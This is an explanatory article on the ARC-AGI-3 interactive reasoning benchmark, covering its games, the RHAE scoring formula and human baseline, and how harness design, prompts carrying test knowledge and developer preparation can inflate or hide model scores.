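# How scaffolding changes scores on interactive reasoning benchmarks, and the rules meant to limit it

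## What ARC-AGI-3 asks of a player and how it is scored

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of 135 small puzzle games that test how efficiently an AI system learns in an unfamiliar situation. It is an interactive reasoning benchmark, meaning that the system gets no explanation of its task and has to figure out how each game works by acting and watching what happens. The ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by Mike Knoop and AI researcher François Chollet, released it on 25 March 2026.

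A score on such a test depends on both the model and the harness. The model is the trained network that takes in the game and picks the moves. The harness, or scaffolding, is the software between the model and the game, which determines what the model sees and what information it can keep from one move to the next. The same model can score very differently under two harnesses, and the people who run these tests disagree about which result describes the model. Much of that disagreement comes from details of the games and the scoring formula.

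The two earlier benchmarks in the series, from 2019 and 2025, consisted of static puzzles. A player saw a few pairs of coloured grids, worked out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applied it to a new grid. All the evidence was there from the start. The ARC Prize Foundation's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark designed to make the player gather the evidence, form a working model of the rules from it, decide what the goal might be, and plan how to reach it.

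### One game, from the player's side

The player sees a frame, which is a grid of up to 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. After each action, the game returns a new frame, or a short sequence of frames if something moves across the board. Nothing changes between turns, so fast reflexes don't help.

ARC Prize's *Actions*, a page of the benchmark's documentation, lists a reset and seven numbered actions. The first four correspond to up, down, left and right. The fifth varies by game and might, for example, rotate or attach an object. The sixth is a click on a chosen cell, and the seventh is an undo. Each game offers only some of these actions. The player can always see which ones are available but must discover what they do, and in games with clicking, nothing marks the cells that respond.

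Nobody tells the player the goal either. When the player meets the winning condition, the level ends and a new one starts, with an extra mechanism or a new combination of old ones. The first level is deliberately easy and serves as a wordless tutorial. Every game has at least six levels. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a harness for these games, counts 183 levels across the 25 public games, with six to ten in each.

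LS20 is one of the public games. The games have four-character codes as names, to avoid giving clues. The player must carry a symbol across the board to a target, and the symbol must match the target. Touching certain markers rotates the symbol or changes its colour. Energy is limited, and each refuelling station works only once. The player gets no written explanation of these rules. One agent that Zeng and colleagues tested assumed the stations were reusable, went back to a used one and ran out of energy.

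The designers tried to keep outside knowledge from helping. The games draw only on what psychologists call core knowledge: that objects persist and collide, that shapes have symmetries and insides, that things fall or bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. The games contain no letters, digits or conventions such as green for "go".

People still bring a lot of prior knowledge to the games. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, recorded 64 people thinking aloud as they played the public games. In BP35, where gravity can point upwards and a click removes a green support, one participant took an object for a teleport pipe like those in Mario games, then dropped the idea when the game behaved otherwise. The researchers catalogued 354 separate mechanisms across the 25 games, about 14 per game. They also sorted the players' actions by purpose: 47.2% only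 pursued a goal, 9.1% only gathered information, and 28.4% did both. These percentages cover only the games that participants completed. Even in those games, players spent a good share of their moves finding things out, and ARC-AGI-3 counts those moves like any others.

### How a language model plays

A language model reads and writes text, so software converts the frame into a block of symbols, one colour value from 0 to 15 for each cell, and sends it to the model with a short prompt. Some harnesses also send a rendered image. At launch, ARC Prize began its prompt with "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." It then asked for an exact action and explained that the last action in the reply would be executed and that the whole reply would be carried to the next turn.

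Before it replies, a current model usually generates reasoning. This is intermediate text, which providers mostly keep private, in which the model works through the position and its options. The model then outputs one action. The software passes that action to the game, adds the new frame to the record and sends the full record back to the model. A long game repeats this loop hundreds of times.

The record soon becomes a problem because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) puts the limit in the official test software at 175,000 characters, after which the oldest messages drop out. A full frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, 42 frames nearly fill the window, even without counting the model's own writing. A person who learned on move 10 that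 the refuelling stations work only once will probably still know it on move 100, but a model has that fact available only if it is still in the window, which depends largely on the harness.

Models also play without knowing how they will be scored. According to OpenAI, they receive each frame and the current level number but never see their score. The launch prompt contains no instruction to use few moves, although the score depends on how many they use.

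### Three sets of games

ARC Prize split the 135 games into three sets. The Public Demo set has 25 games, which anyone can play or download. The Semi-Private set has 55 withheld games, which ARC Prize uses to test commercial models through their providers' interfaces. This sends the games through other companies' systems, so ARC Prize accepts a small risk that they leak. The Private set has another 55 games for the prize competition, and very few partners have access to it.

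The public games are a poor sample of the rest. ARC Prize made them easier and more fun to introduce people to the benchmark. It gave the withheld games harder problems and mostly different mechanisms, so that practising on the public games would help little. It also withheld more games than it released, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which set it comes from. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using the same official software, scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the Semi-Private ones.

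### The human baseline

The score compares an AI system with people whom ARC Prize recruited from the general public, without selecting for any skill, and tested in person at a centre in San Francisco. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 14 April 2026, reports 458 participants. The *ARC-AGI-3* report, in a version dated 20 April, reports 486, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. Sessions lasted 90 minutes. Testers prompted people to wrap up a game after 20 minutes and stopped them at 30; the median attempt took 7.4 minutes. Participants received a fixed fee of $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they solved.

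Each person had one attempt at a game they had never seen before. They could restart the level they were on but could not go back to a finished one. ARC Prize gave them the same prompt the models got and showed them the available actions, but did not tell them that the test was related to AI. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* notes that the human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad, so a run in which the model writes and executes programs is a different kind of test.

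A game entered the benchmark only if at least two people independently solved all of its levels. The line "Humans score 100%" in ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) refers to this rule, not to the typical person's score. In ARC Prize's table for the public games, 145 of 342 plays (about 42%) ended with the game solved. All ten people who tried R11L finished it, but only two of fourteen finished BP35. OpenAI estimates from the published gameplay logs that the average tester would score 48%. That estimate comes from a company whose models were doing badly on the test at the time, but the completion counts also suggest that the average is well below 100%.

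The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among players who completed it. If the number of players is even, ARC Prize uses the higher of the two middle counts, so with four players the third-best sets the baseline. At launch, the baseline was the second-best player's action count. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) dates the change to 14 April. The foundation made it because, in at least one level, an unlucky early choice could put the lowest action count out of reach however well a person played afterwards.

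This calculation excludes players who got stuck. Two of twelve players completed the last level of SP80, so the slower of those two is the baseline there. On late levels of hard games, the "human" baseline therefore reflects only the few players who got that far, which makes it stricter than the word suggests.

### From actions to a score

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE, which ARC Prize pronounces "ray". An action is one move that the game registers, so reasoning and calls to software tools do not count. A model can deliberate for an hour or test a hundred plans in a simulation before making a move, and only the move counts. People's thinking is not counted either, but they had to do it all in their heads. The rule therefore favors any harness that replaces moves in the game with computation.

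For a level with a human baseline of h actions, which the agent completes in a actions, the level score is

S = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

An agent that matches the human baseline on a level scores 1. One that takes twice as many actions scores 0.25, and one that takes ten times as many scores 0.01. ARC Prize squares the ratio of human to agent actions because it thought the plain ratio, which would give 0.5 for twice as many actions, penalized wasted actions too little. An agent that does not complete the level scores 0.

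The cap of 1.15 limits how much an agent can gain by beating the baseline. Suppose people need 20 actions for a level and an agent finds an exploit that needs two. Without a cap, that one level would dominate the game's score. At launch the cap was 1, so a player could beat the baseline by a wide margin on every level but one, fall slightly short on that one, and end below 100%. The extra 0.15 lets a player's results on strong levels make up for a weak one.

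Sources differ on whether the cap applies before or after squaring. The equation in the *ARC-AGI-3* report caps the ratio and then squares it, which would allow a level score of 1.3225, although the surrounding text gives the maximum as 115%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, the documentation to which the changelog refers readers for the rules, squares first and caps the level score at 1.15. Zeng and colleagues also use this version, which is the one given above. The order matters for strong players. For example, if an agent earns the maximum on the first four levels of a five-level game, it can still score 100% for the game while using about 20% more actions than the baseline on the last level under the documented rule, or 68% more under the report's equation.

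Level scores combine into a game score by a weighted average, in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on. Later levels demand more understanding, and the first can fall to chance: on the opening level of LS20, the designers calculated that random play wins once in 355 tries. A second cap then limits the game score to the weighted share of levels completed, so that speed on the early levels cannot stand in for the later ones. For a game of n levels, of which the agent completes the first k,

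game score = min( (1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n), (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + k·Sₖ) / (1 + 2 + … + n) )

The benchmark score is the plain average over all games in the set.

In a five-level game, the length ARC Prize uses in its own examples, an agent might complete the first three levels and fail on the fourth.

| Level | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
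| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | – | not completed | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | – | not reached | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 4.5 and the weights to 15, so the game score is 4.5/15, or 30%. The completion cap does not affect this score, but it would have limited the agent to 6/15, or 40%, however few actions it used on the first three levels. In a six-level game, the shortest in the benchmark, the same play would earn 21%.

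An agent that takes five times the human number of actions on a level earns (1/5)², or 4%. In official runs, ARC Prize ends an attempt once the agent has taken that many actions on a level, because testing a model on the full set can cost tens of thousands of dollars. A system could in principle solve every level of every game at that pace and score 4%. Another could complete the first level of each six-level game at human pace, get stuck on the second, and score 4.8%. RHAE alone doesn't show whether a model failed to understand the games or solved them slowly, so it has to be read alongside the number of levels completed.

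### Scores at launch

The *ARC-AGI-3* report gives March 2026 results for four leading models, tested on the Semi-Private set without added tools. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.10%. Slow play alone cannot explain scores this low, because under the five-fold limit any completed level earns at least 4% of its weight. A total of 0.50% therefore means that Opus 4.6 completed at most an eighth of the levels, counted by weight. By September 2026, ARC Prize had measured OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same set at 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

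## What counts as the model and what counts as the harness

GPT-6 Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% came from the same trained network playing the same 55 games. Both scores are correct, so neither measures the network alone. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, treat the system being tested as a pair, S = (M, H), where M is a pretrained model and H is the program through which it acts. A benchmark measures S, so any conclusion about M has to be inferred.

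That inference is hard because a harness's effect depends on the model using it. Lehmann and Vahdati had models write their own harnesses for ARC-AGI-3, then tested some models with harnesses that other models had written. Harnesses written by GPT-5.6 Sol did not raise the low scores of two other models, Terra and Luna. Sol's score stayed near zero when it used harnesses written by Anthropic's Sonnet.

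Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, put the problem in statistical terms. If B(M, H) is the score of model M with harness H, the variance of scores over many such pairs splits into three parts:

Var(B) = variance between models + variance between harnesses + interaction

The variance between models reflects differences in their average scores across harnesses, and the variance between harnesses reflects differences in their average scores across models. The interaction reflects pairings that score unusually high or low given those averages. If the interaction were zero, a tester could estimate how much a harness adds and subtract that from any model's score. When it is large, the amount to subtract depends on the model.

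### The parts of a harness

A harness for ARC-AGI-3 can have six parts, though simple ones lack some of them:

- Instructions are the text that the model receives along with the game. They may be one line or several pages of advice.
- The display is the form in which the game reaches the model. Lehmann and Vahdati mention raw images, grids of symbols, summaries of the objects on the board and lists of what changed since the last frame. A list of changes spares the model from comparing two grids of 4,096 cells.
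- Memory covers what stays available from earlier turns and in what form, whether as a full record, a summary or the model's own notes.
- Tools are anything the model can call on besides the game's own actions, such as a code interpreter.
- The control loop is the code that runs the cycle of turns. It fixes whether one reply may contain several actions, what happens after an error and when to stop.
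- Helper agents are extra model calls with their own roles. In Arcgentica, a harness from the company Symbolica AI, a coordinating model never touches the game. It sends out subagents, which report back in short summaries, so its own record stays small. *Beyond the Model* (2026), on software engineering agents, notes that such delegation also adds communication overhead.

The benchmark prescribes none of this. It fixes the games and the actions, and whoever runs the test fills in the rest.

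Zhang and colleagues describe the model's role with the formula aₜ ~ π(· | c(sₜ)), where sₜ is everything on record at turn t, c is the harness's selection from that record, π is the model and aₜ is its next output. The model has access only to c(sₜ). From this they conclude that adaptation and error recovery over a long task are properties of the harness and not of the model. That claim is too strong for any harness in which the model writes its own notes, because c(sₜ) then contains the model's conclusions. A better model will have better notes to work from, even with the same harness.

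### Every test has a harness

*ARC-AGI-3*, the benchmark's technical report, states that the official leaderboard "will not use a harness". It then prints the prompt that every model received, which includes the rule that the whole reply would carry over to the next turn. That rule was a design choice, and so were how much history to keep and whether to keep the model's private reasoning. ARC Prize's documentation for its test software describes another, which is that the software tries again if a structured reply is invalid instead of searching the text for a usable action.

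"No harness" is defensible under a narrower definition of "harness". De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, proposes four necessary conditions for an agent harness: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface to an outside environment; active management of what enters and leaves the model's context; and at least one check or limit that works even if the model doesn't follow instructions. Software that only accumulates history fails the third condition, and de Macedo calls it a naive wrapper. The launch software came close to that, since it appended each turn and dropped the oldest text when space ran out.

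De Macedo's definition helps distinguish a product like Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from a few lines of glue code, but it is less useful for interpreting a score, because the glue code can determine the result just as well. ARC Prize meant to exclude "task-specific external handholding", meaning a custom harness built or tuned for this benchmark. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* has since dropped the older wording and calls the minimal interface the Standard harness.

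### Score inflation and its reverse

Education researchers used the term "score inflation" well before language models existed. The Institute of Education Sciences' *Developing More Effective Test-Based Accountability by Improving Validity Under High-Stakes Conditions* summarises a project that Daniel Koretz of Harvard began in 2011. It applies the term to schools held accountable for their test results, where gains in scores can far exceed the gains in learning they are meant to indicate. The pupils did get those marks, but the marks are not good evidence that they learned that much more.

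A score is inflated only relative to a claim. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, state the standard view in testing theory that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write this as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement M(F) of some models F, together with assumptions A, implies an inference I. In their procedure, a researcher states the inference, lists the conditions it needs, looks for evidence on each one, and then narrows the inference to what the evidence supports.

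Suppose a system scores 100% on the 25 public games. Showing that it plays those games about as efficiently as the human baseline requires little more than an honest record of the run. Showing that it would do as well on new games also requires testing it on games that had no influence on how anyone built it. Concluding that its *model* learns unfamiliar games as efficiently as people do further requires assuming that the harness supplied none of the learning and that the people had comparable aids. If either assumption is false, the score can overstate the model's ability even if it fairly describes the system's performance.

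Comparisons between models go wrong in the same way. When Astra's results came out, many outlets compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 99.9% came from the Provider Adapter harness and the 7.8% from the Standard one, and admits that TNW's own launch coverage made the same comparison. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, a gap of about 55 points instead of 92. That is still a large advance, but the other 37 points can't be attributed to Astra being the better model without knowing what Sol would have scored on the same games with the Provider Adapter.

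A harness can also hide a model's ability. OpenAI found that the official software discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model could read its past moves and short comments but not the plans behind them. Keeping the reasoning, and summarising old history instead of deleting it, roughly tripled the score on the public games. OpenAI had an obvious interest in that result, but neither setting contains any information about the games, so the rise is good evidence that the original score understated what Sol could do.

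*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, calls the shortfall an elicitation gap, where elicitation means whatever a tester does to bring out an ability. On this account, a claim about a model's abilities that omits the elicitation method is only a claim about a testing configuration. This applies most to low scores. A high score shows that a model can succeed in at least one set-up, but a model that scores low in one may still succeed in another.

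A harness that does a moderate share of the work may not avoid both errors. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tried three levels of harness on a data-handling task. All the models tied when the harness made every important decision. Differences appeared when it left everything to the model, but the weakest models' scores didn't distinguish wrong choices when something broke from failures at the mechanical job of writing out the records. The middle level took over the mechanical work and left the model only the choice between retrying and skipping. This explained why some models had scored zero, but it didn't separate the models well. An ARC-AGI-3 score has the same ambiguity, since a model can fail a level because it never understood a refuelling station or because it understood it and then lost the record. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends that anyone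 interested in the model itself test it through several harnesses and report how much the conclusions change.

### Preparation by the developer

ARC Prize cares most about the claim concerning general intelligence, and judging that claim depends on what the developer prepared the system for, as well as on the line between model and harness. In 2019 Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce almost any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. Using a task that is new to the system isn't enough, since the developer may have foreseen the task and prepared for it. Chollet's stricter standard, developer-aware generalisation, requires a system to cope with situations that neither it nor its developer had prepared for.

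A developer can easily build their own preparation for a benchmark into a harness. If an engineer watches an agent fail, adds a tool and rewrites the prompt, the improvement is in the engineer's understanding, which Lehmann and Vahdati describe as "transferred into the system by hand". Training can build the same preparation into the network's weights, so the *ARC-AGI-3* report defines two kinds of overfitting, each of which can happen in the harness or the weights. Task-specific overfitting means preparing an agent with knowledge of particular public games and then testing it on those games. Domain-specific overfitting means preparing it for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, for example by writing strategies into the harness or training on synthetic lookalikes.

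The standard can't require a system to have no preparation, because a general-purpose model has already learned from descriptions of many video games, much as a human tester may already know Mario's pipes. The report instead rules out special preparation for this benchmark and compares an acceptable model to a person who walks into the testing centre for the first time. That comparison doesn't settle how much general training on puzzle games would count as special preparation.

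### Hard cases

An element belongs to the harness if the tester added it, but it inflates a claim about the model only if it brings in outside knowledge of the games or does work that the model would otherwise have to do.

The one-line prompt is part of the harness because ARC Prize wrote it. It helps a little, since the model learns from it that the task is a game that can be won and that its written replies will still be there on the next turn. But the prompt doesn't inflate the score, because it contains nothing about how any particular game works. An equally short line about how certain markers in LS20 rotate the symbol would give away part of what that game tests.

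Notes are a mixed case because the harness provides the place to keep them but the model writes them. While playing S5I5 through the Standard harness, Astra invented a shorthand in which "rotate=(49,18)" recorded which cell to click to turn a mechanism, and "retract10 to2" was one step of a plan. ARC Prize had not given it this notation. The model deserves credit for those notes and for judging what was worth keeping. A model that understands a game but takes poor notes will look worse than it should to a reader who only wants to know whether it understood.

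Retained reasoning resembles notes, except that the provider's software stores it and the tester can't read it. It is a harness setting because the tester switches it on, but it only gives back to the model what the model has already worked out. OpenAI also trains its models with their earlier reasoning in view, so a test that removes it puts them in an unfamiliar position. A high score with this setting is fair evidence that Astra can learn these games, but not that it should rank above a model that played without an equivalent. One reservation about compaction is that a tester who can't inspect the shortened history can't tell how well the provider's software summarized the original.

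A code interpreter run by the tester preserves the model's work, and it also carries out searches and checks that the model would otherwise have to do in its reasoning. RHAE doesn't count these. Calculators raised the same problem in schools. Peh and colleagues recount that the SAT, the US college admission test, began to permit them in 1994, and that the US national assessment sorts its mathematics questions by their relation to the calculator. Allowing calculators changed what a test measured, from what a person can do unaided to what the person can do with the tool. A general-purpose interpreter contains no information about the games and is useless until the model works out what to program, so a score achieved with one can still be evidence of the model's learning. But the score measures the model with its tool, and presenting it as unaided reasoning, or as a like-for-like comparison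 with the human testers, overstates the result.

If the same interpreter runs behind the provider's interface, the tester adds nothing, so the interpreter counts as part of the model by the definition used here. ARC Prize's policy is to leave optional tools off and declare any that it turns on. That policy doesn't cover a tool that a provider runs unseen, and the technical report acknowledges that models could be using their own tools inside what it calls a black box. Counting such a tool as part of the model is consistent but uncomfortable, because the comparison with people is as strained as before and nobody outside the company can tell whether a tool is running. "The model" here means a commercial service, and a claim about the network inside it would need the provider's cooperation.

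Programs that the model writes during play are like its notes. In TU93, a maze game with guards, Astra played through the PRO-LONG harness, which let it run code. It first wrote a program for finding its way, then one for combat and one for moving patrols, and used a fourth to check its predictions against the game. Astra learned the rules in those programs by playing, so the understanding is the model's, but the speed and reliability of running them come from the tool.

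It is a different case when the model writes its program before the test. Each model in Lehmann and Vahdati's study built a whole harness and revised it twice, using feedback from five public games, with no human edits. The model acted as its own developer, so those five games were no longer new to it. Only the twenty games not used in the revisions could test whether the harness worked on other games.

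In the most extreme case, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on every public game by repeating recorded human moves, to show how little a public score can mean. The score is accurate for the games played, but none of it reflects a model's ability, because no model needs to understand anything.

The opposite case is a model trained on thousands of lookalike games and then run through the Standard harness. There is no custom software and the skill is in the weights, so checking only the harness would reveal nothing wrong. By Chollet's standard, the score is still inflated as evidence of general intelligence, because the developer prepared the model for this kind of task. The technical report describes how easily developers can prepare models for the older static puzzles by having a model repeatedly generate new ones, solve them, verify the answers and train on the reasoning that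 worked. As evidence that something like this has happened, the report quotes Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think using the benchmark's numbering of colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the numbering nor ARC-AGI. This is good evidence that the model was trained on ARC data, but it doesn't show how much of its score depended on that.

### Why the boundary moves

The line between model and harness also shifts over time. The technical report gives the example of chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. By its account, the technique began as a harness that outside researchers wrapped around OpenAI's GPT-3. OpenAI then developed it internally, under the names Q* and Strawberry, and finally sold it as a model, o1, which reasons without being prompted to. ARC Prize expects the best general ideas from harness research to become part of models in the same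 way.

A score "without a harness" in 2026 therefore includes abilities that a tester in 2022 would have had to add. Readers also assign credit differently for the same technique: they credit the harness if an independent researcher adds a general method for keeping track of rules, but the model if a provider trains it to use that method unprompted. It is more consistent to judge a method by whether it is specific to the benchmark than by which company's software contains it, because a note-taking method that helps with any long task is not preparation for ARC-AGI-3, wherever it runs.

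Zhang and colleagues doubt that models will absorb their harnesses altogether. They observe that Anthropic redesigned the parts of Claude Code as its models improved but did not remove them, and they argue that a better model cannot make up for missing feedback. On ARC-AGI-3, though, the amount of harness a model needs has clearly shrunk. Lehmann and Vahdati report that Astra scored between 92.6% and 97.6% with harnesses it built for itself, and they compare this with its official score of 99.9% with a simple harness that preserved its reasoning. The game sets differ, so the small gap means little, but with its reasoning preserved Astra had almost nothing left to gain from a more elaborate harness.

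## Prompts that carry knowledge of the test

The easiest part of a harness to change is the text the model reads before its first move. At launch, ARC Prize kept that text to five sentences totaling 40 words. Only the first two sentences concern the game. The last, about carrying the whole reply forward, applies only to the launch software. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now lists results from the Standard harness, which carries forward notes the model selects, and from the Provider Adapter.

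The launch prompt contains nothing about levels, what any control does or what counts as winning. Anyone who has played a few public games could write a more useful prompt in ten minutes. A model given that prompt would start with information the human testers lacked, because ARC Prize gave the testers the same short launch prompt.

### What a few extra sentences can do

ARC Prize's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3*, names the four abilities the benchmark tests: exploration (getting information by acting), modelling (working out the rules), goal-setting (deciding what to aim for) and planning (which includes carrying out the plan and correcting it).

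The public game FT09, as Lehmann and Vahdati describe it, requires all four. Clicking a tile cycles its colour. Small patterned tiles show which neighbours must match a reference colour and which must differ from it, and later levels add controls that change several tiles together. A player given only the official prompt has to find the tiles that respond to clicks, notice the colour cycle, guess that the patterned tiles are clues, and then work out which clicks satisfy them all.

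Suppose the prompt describes the test as a puzzle game whose levels build on one another. This mostly makes goal-setting easier, because the player has reason to look for a state that ends the level rather than, say, a running total to increase. It also helps a little with modelling, because the player can expect old rules to still apply and doesn't have to start from nothing on each level.

When a prompt tells the model to try every control once and note the result, the model still takes those actions, but someone else has decided how it should explore. A harness can save those actions too by telling the model that the first four controls are documented as up, down, left and right. It is harder to help with clicking, because useful advice has to indicate which of a board's many cells are worth a click. ARC Prize's (2026) announcement of the first milestone prize in its Kaggle competition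 describes an entry with a built-in preference for small, button-like shapes in rare colours.

A prompt that describes typical objects and goals leaves the model with less modelling to do and, above all, less goal-setting. This is probably the most valuable kind of hint, because a player can usually see what a control does as soon as they use it but can confirm a guess about the goal only by reaching it. A sentence such as "you often have to make one thing match another" would fit both FT09 and LS20, in which the player carries a symbol to its target. Given a few sentences like that, the model can check the board against a list of likely goals instead of coming up with one itself.

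ARC Prize wants the difficulty to lie in reasoning and not in perception, but changing the display makes modelling easier too. A program that turns a grid into a list of objects needs a rule for what counts as an object, such as connected cells of one colour, and whoever wrote that rule has already done some of the interpreting. The rule can also mislead, because this one would list a two-coloured object as two objects. A list of changes gives even more help. "The block moved four cells right after action 4" is close to being a rule of the game, and a model that is given this sentence may also need less exploration, because it can confirm the rule with fewer repeated moves.

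Other display choices leave information out. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes an agent that receives each board as both a text grid and an image. When one action produces several frames, the software passes on the first and last if they differ, and otherwise picks key frames that summarise the movement. This saves space in the context window, but the software, not the model, selects which parts of an animation the model sees.

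None of these additions helps much with planning. A player who knows every rule of FT09 still has to work out which clicks to make. To make planning easier, a tester has to write a strategy into the prompt or give the model code tools to search for one.

RHAE magnifies the benefit of a hint that saves actions, because it squares the ratio of human to agent actions. On a level with a human baseline of 20 actions, a model that needs 40 scores 0.25. If a better prompt saves it ten actions, it scores 0.44. The human baseline includes the actions people took to discover the same facts for themselves. The effect is even larger when a hint about the goal lets a model finish a level it would otherwise have failed, because that gives it access to the later levels.

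### Two kinds of overfitting

The technical report's two kinds of overfitting differ in how widely a hint is useful. One of ARC Prize's own sample agents is an example of the task-specific kind, which is preparation for particular public games. The prompt in this GuidedLLM template contains explicit rules and strategy for one game. ARC Prize labels the template as educational and warns that it won't generalise to other games. Such a prompt reduces the need for all four abilities.

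Models can also write the hints. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes a project in which agents learn from one another's game manuals. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42 on the public games after learning from manuals that GPT-5.6 had produced. That may be a good demonstration of how one model can teach another, but the score badly overstates how well Gemini learns an unfamiliar game, since much of the learning had happened before Gemini played.

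The preference for button-like shapes is an example of domain-specific overfitting, because it doesn't contain the solution to any one game but would be a poor guide to most things outside this benchmark. Another example is a-evolve, an agent listed on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* with nine skills extracted from competition logs. Its self-reported score on the public games is 12.3%, so having such skills doesn't guarantee a good result.

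The two kinds of knowledge need different tests. Testing on withheld games will reveal a prompt full of facts about LS20, because those facts are useless in other games. General advice about buttons and matching shapes can raise scores on withheld games too, so they can't be used to detect it. ARC Prize objects that this advice improves results on the benchmark "without improving performance on any other domain", and checking that would take tasks from outside ARC-AGI-3.

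ARC Prize defines this category very broadly, counting even a person's choice of which tools to include as human intelligence added to the system. By that definition, almost any harness is suspect if its builder knew what it was for, even if it contains no advice. A narrower definition would cover only text that wouldn't help an agent with an unrelated task. It would exclude "Keep notes on what each action did" but include "look for a shape that matches the one you carry".

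### Symbolica's launch-day score

The dispute over where to draw this line began on launch day, 25 March 2026, when the company Symbolica published a score of 36.08%, which it called "unverified", on the public games. It used Anthropic's Opus 4.6 with its own software framework, Agentica. Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the system passed 113 of 182 playable levels and finished seven of the 25 games, for $1,005. Symbolica compared this with 0.25% for Opus 4.6 without the harness, at a cost of $8,900.

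In this harness, a coordinating model called the orchestrator left all the play to helper agents. The builders wrote prompts for this arrangement and published them with the code.

Symbolica's system scored 97.60% on CN04 but 0.22% on BP35. It scored below 10% on eight games, including R11L, which all ten of ARC Prize's human testers had finished. Its score on R11L was 4.76%, exactly what a player gets for completing the first of six levels at human pace and none of the others.

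Commenters on the forum Hacker News argued mainly about the prompts. In *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, lairv, the user who posted the link, wrote that using a harness ruled the result out of the official leaderboard, but that its authors said the harness wasn't specific to ARC-AGI. Chollet replied, "It is 100% ARC-AGI-3 specific though, just read through the prompts". Another commenter who had looked at the prompts described "a ton of knowledge encoded about the tasks at hand".

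A former contributor to Agentica, who had not worked on the ARC-AGI-3 system, defended it in the same thread. They argued that the framework is a general way to connect an agent to any software, that the connections for a given application are inevitably specific to it, and that a harness should always include advice on how best to use its tools. They said the aim was to see how well an agent could do with a simple, efficient interface "short of telling the agent any solutions".

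Both sides can be right, because they were describing different software. The framework does have other uses. A month earlier, Symbolica's *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026) had reported 85.28% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, using the same framework and an agent of 350 lines of Python. But the system that scored 36% also included prompts and an interface written for ARC-AGI-3, which makes it a custom harness. The defence also amounts to a concession on the point that mattered to Chollet, because withholding the solutions avoids the crudest task-specific overfitting but leaves plenty of room for domain-specific overfitting.

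Symbolica's scores by game give a little support to the claim that its prompts held no solutions. Before launch, ARC Prize had hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, LS20, FT09 and VC33, while keeping the other public games from them. If Symbolica had also prepared on those three games and written answers into its prompts, its scores on them should be unusually high. It scored 7.13%, 77.59% and 17.14%, an average of about 34.0%, which is slightly below its overall result. The evidence is weak because the post doesn't identify the games Symbolica had studied.

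The low scores in Symbolica's headline comparison probably come from the harder, withheld games, though its chart presents all the results as public-set scores. The four models it uses for comparison are the same four that ARC Prize listed at launch, and ARC Prize reports no public-set scores on its official leaderboard. Opus 4.6 also ran at different reasoning settings, "Max" in the comparison and "High" in Symbolica's harness. At least one reader was confused about what was being tested and asked in the thread what would happen if Opus got the same harness, although Opus was already the model inside it.

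The 36% is still an accurate report of how one system did on 25 public games, and Opus 4.6 could evidently do far more in some set-ups than its official score suggested. But the run can't show how much of the gain came from the prompts, or whether any of it would carry over to unseen games.

### Scores that come from human knowledge alone

The human-replay harness, with which ARC Prize gets 100% on the public games without using a model, works only because the games are reproducible. During development, ARC Prize replayed recorded wins and losses of each game and checked that the engine gave the same outcome. Once the game is identified, a program can therefore replay a stored list of moves without processing any frames.

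The community leaderboard has a similar-sounding entry called "Human Intelligence Harness". ARC Prize credits it to the ARC Prize Foundation and describes it as "Maximum human intelligence built into an agent harness". The entry is dated 14 April 2026 and has a score of 95.3% on the public games, with no cost listed. On the same day, ARC Prize released 342 recordings of people playing the public games.

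ARC Prize doesn't equate the two in either place, and their scores differ. The 14 April change to the scoring rules can't explain the gap. It made the human baseline more lenient and raised the cap on each level, so it couldn't have lowered the score of a fixed list of moves. The 20 April version of the technical report also still gave 100%, six days after the date on the leaderboard entry.

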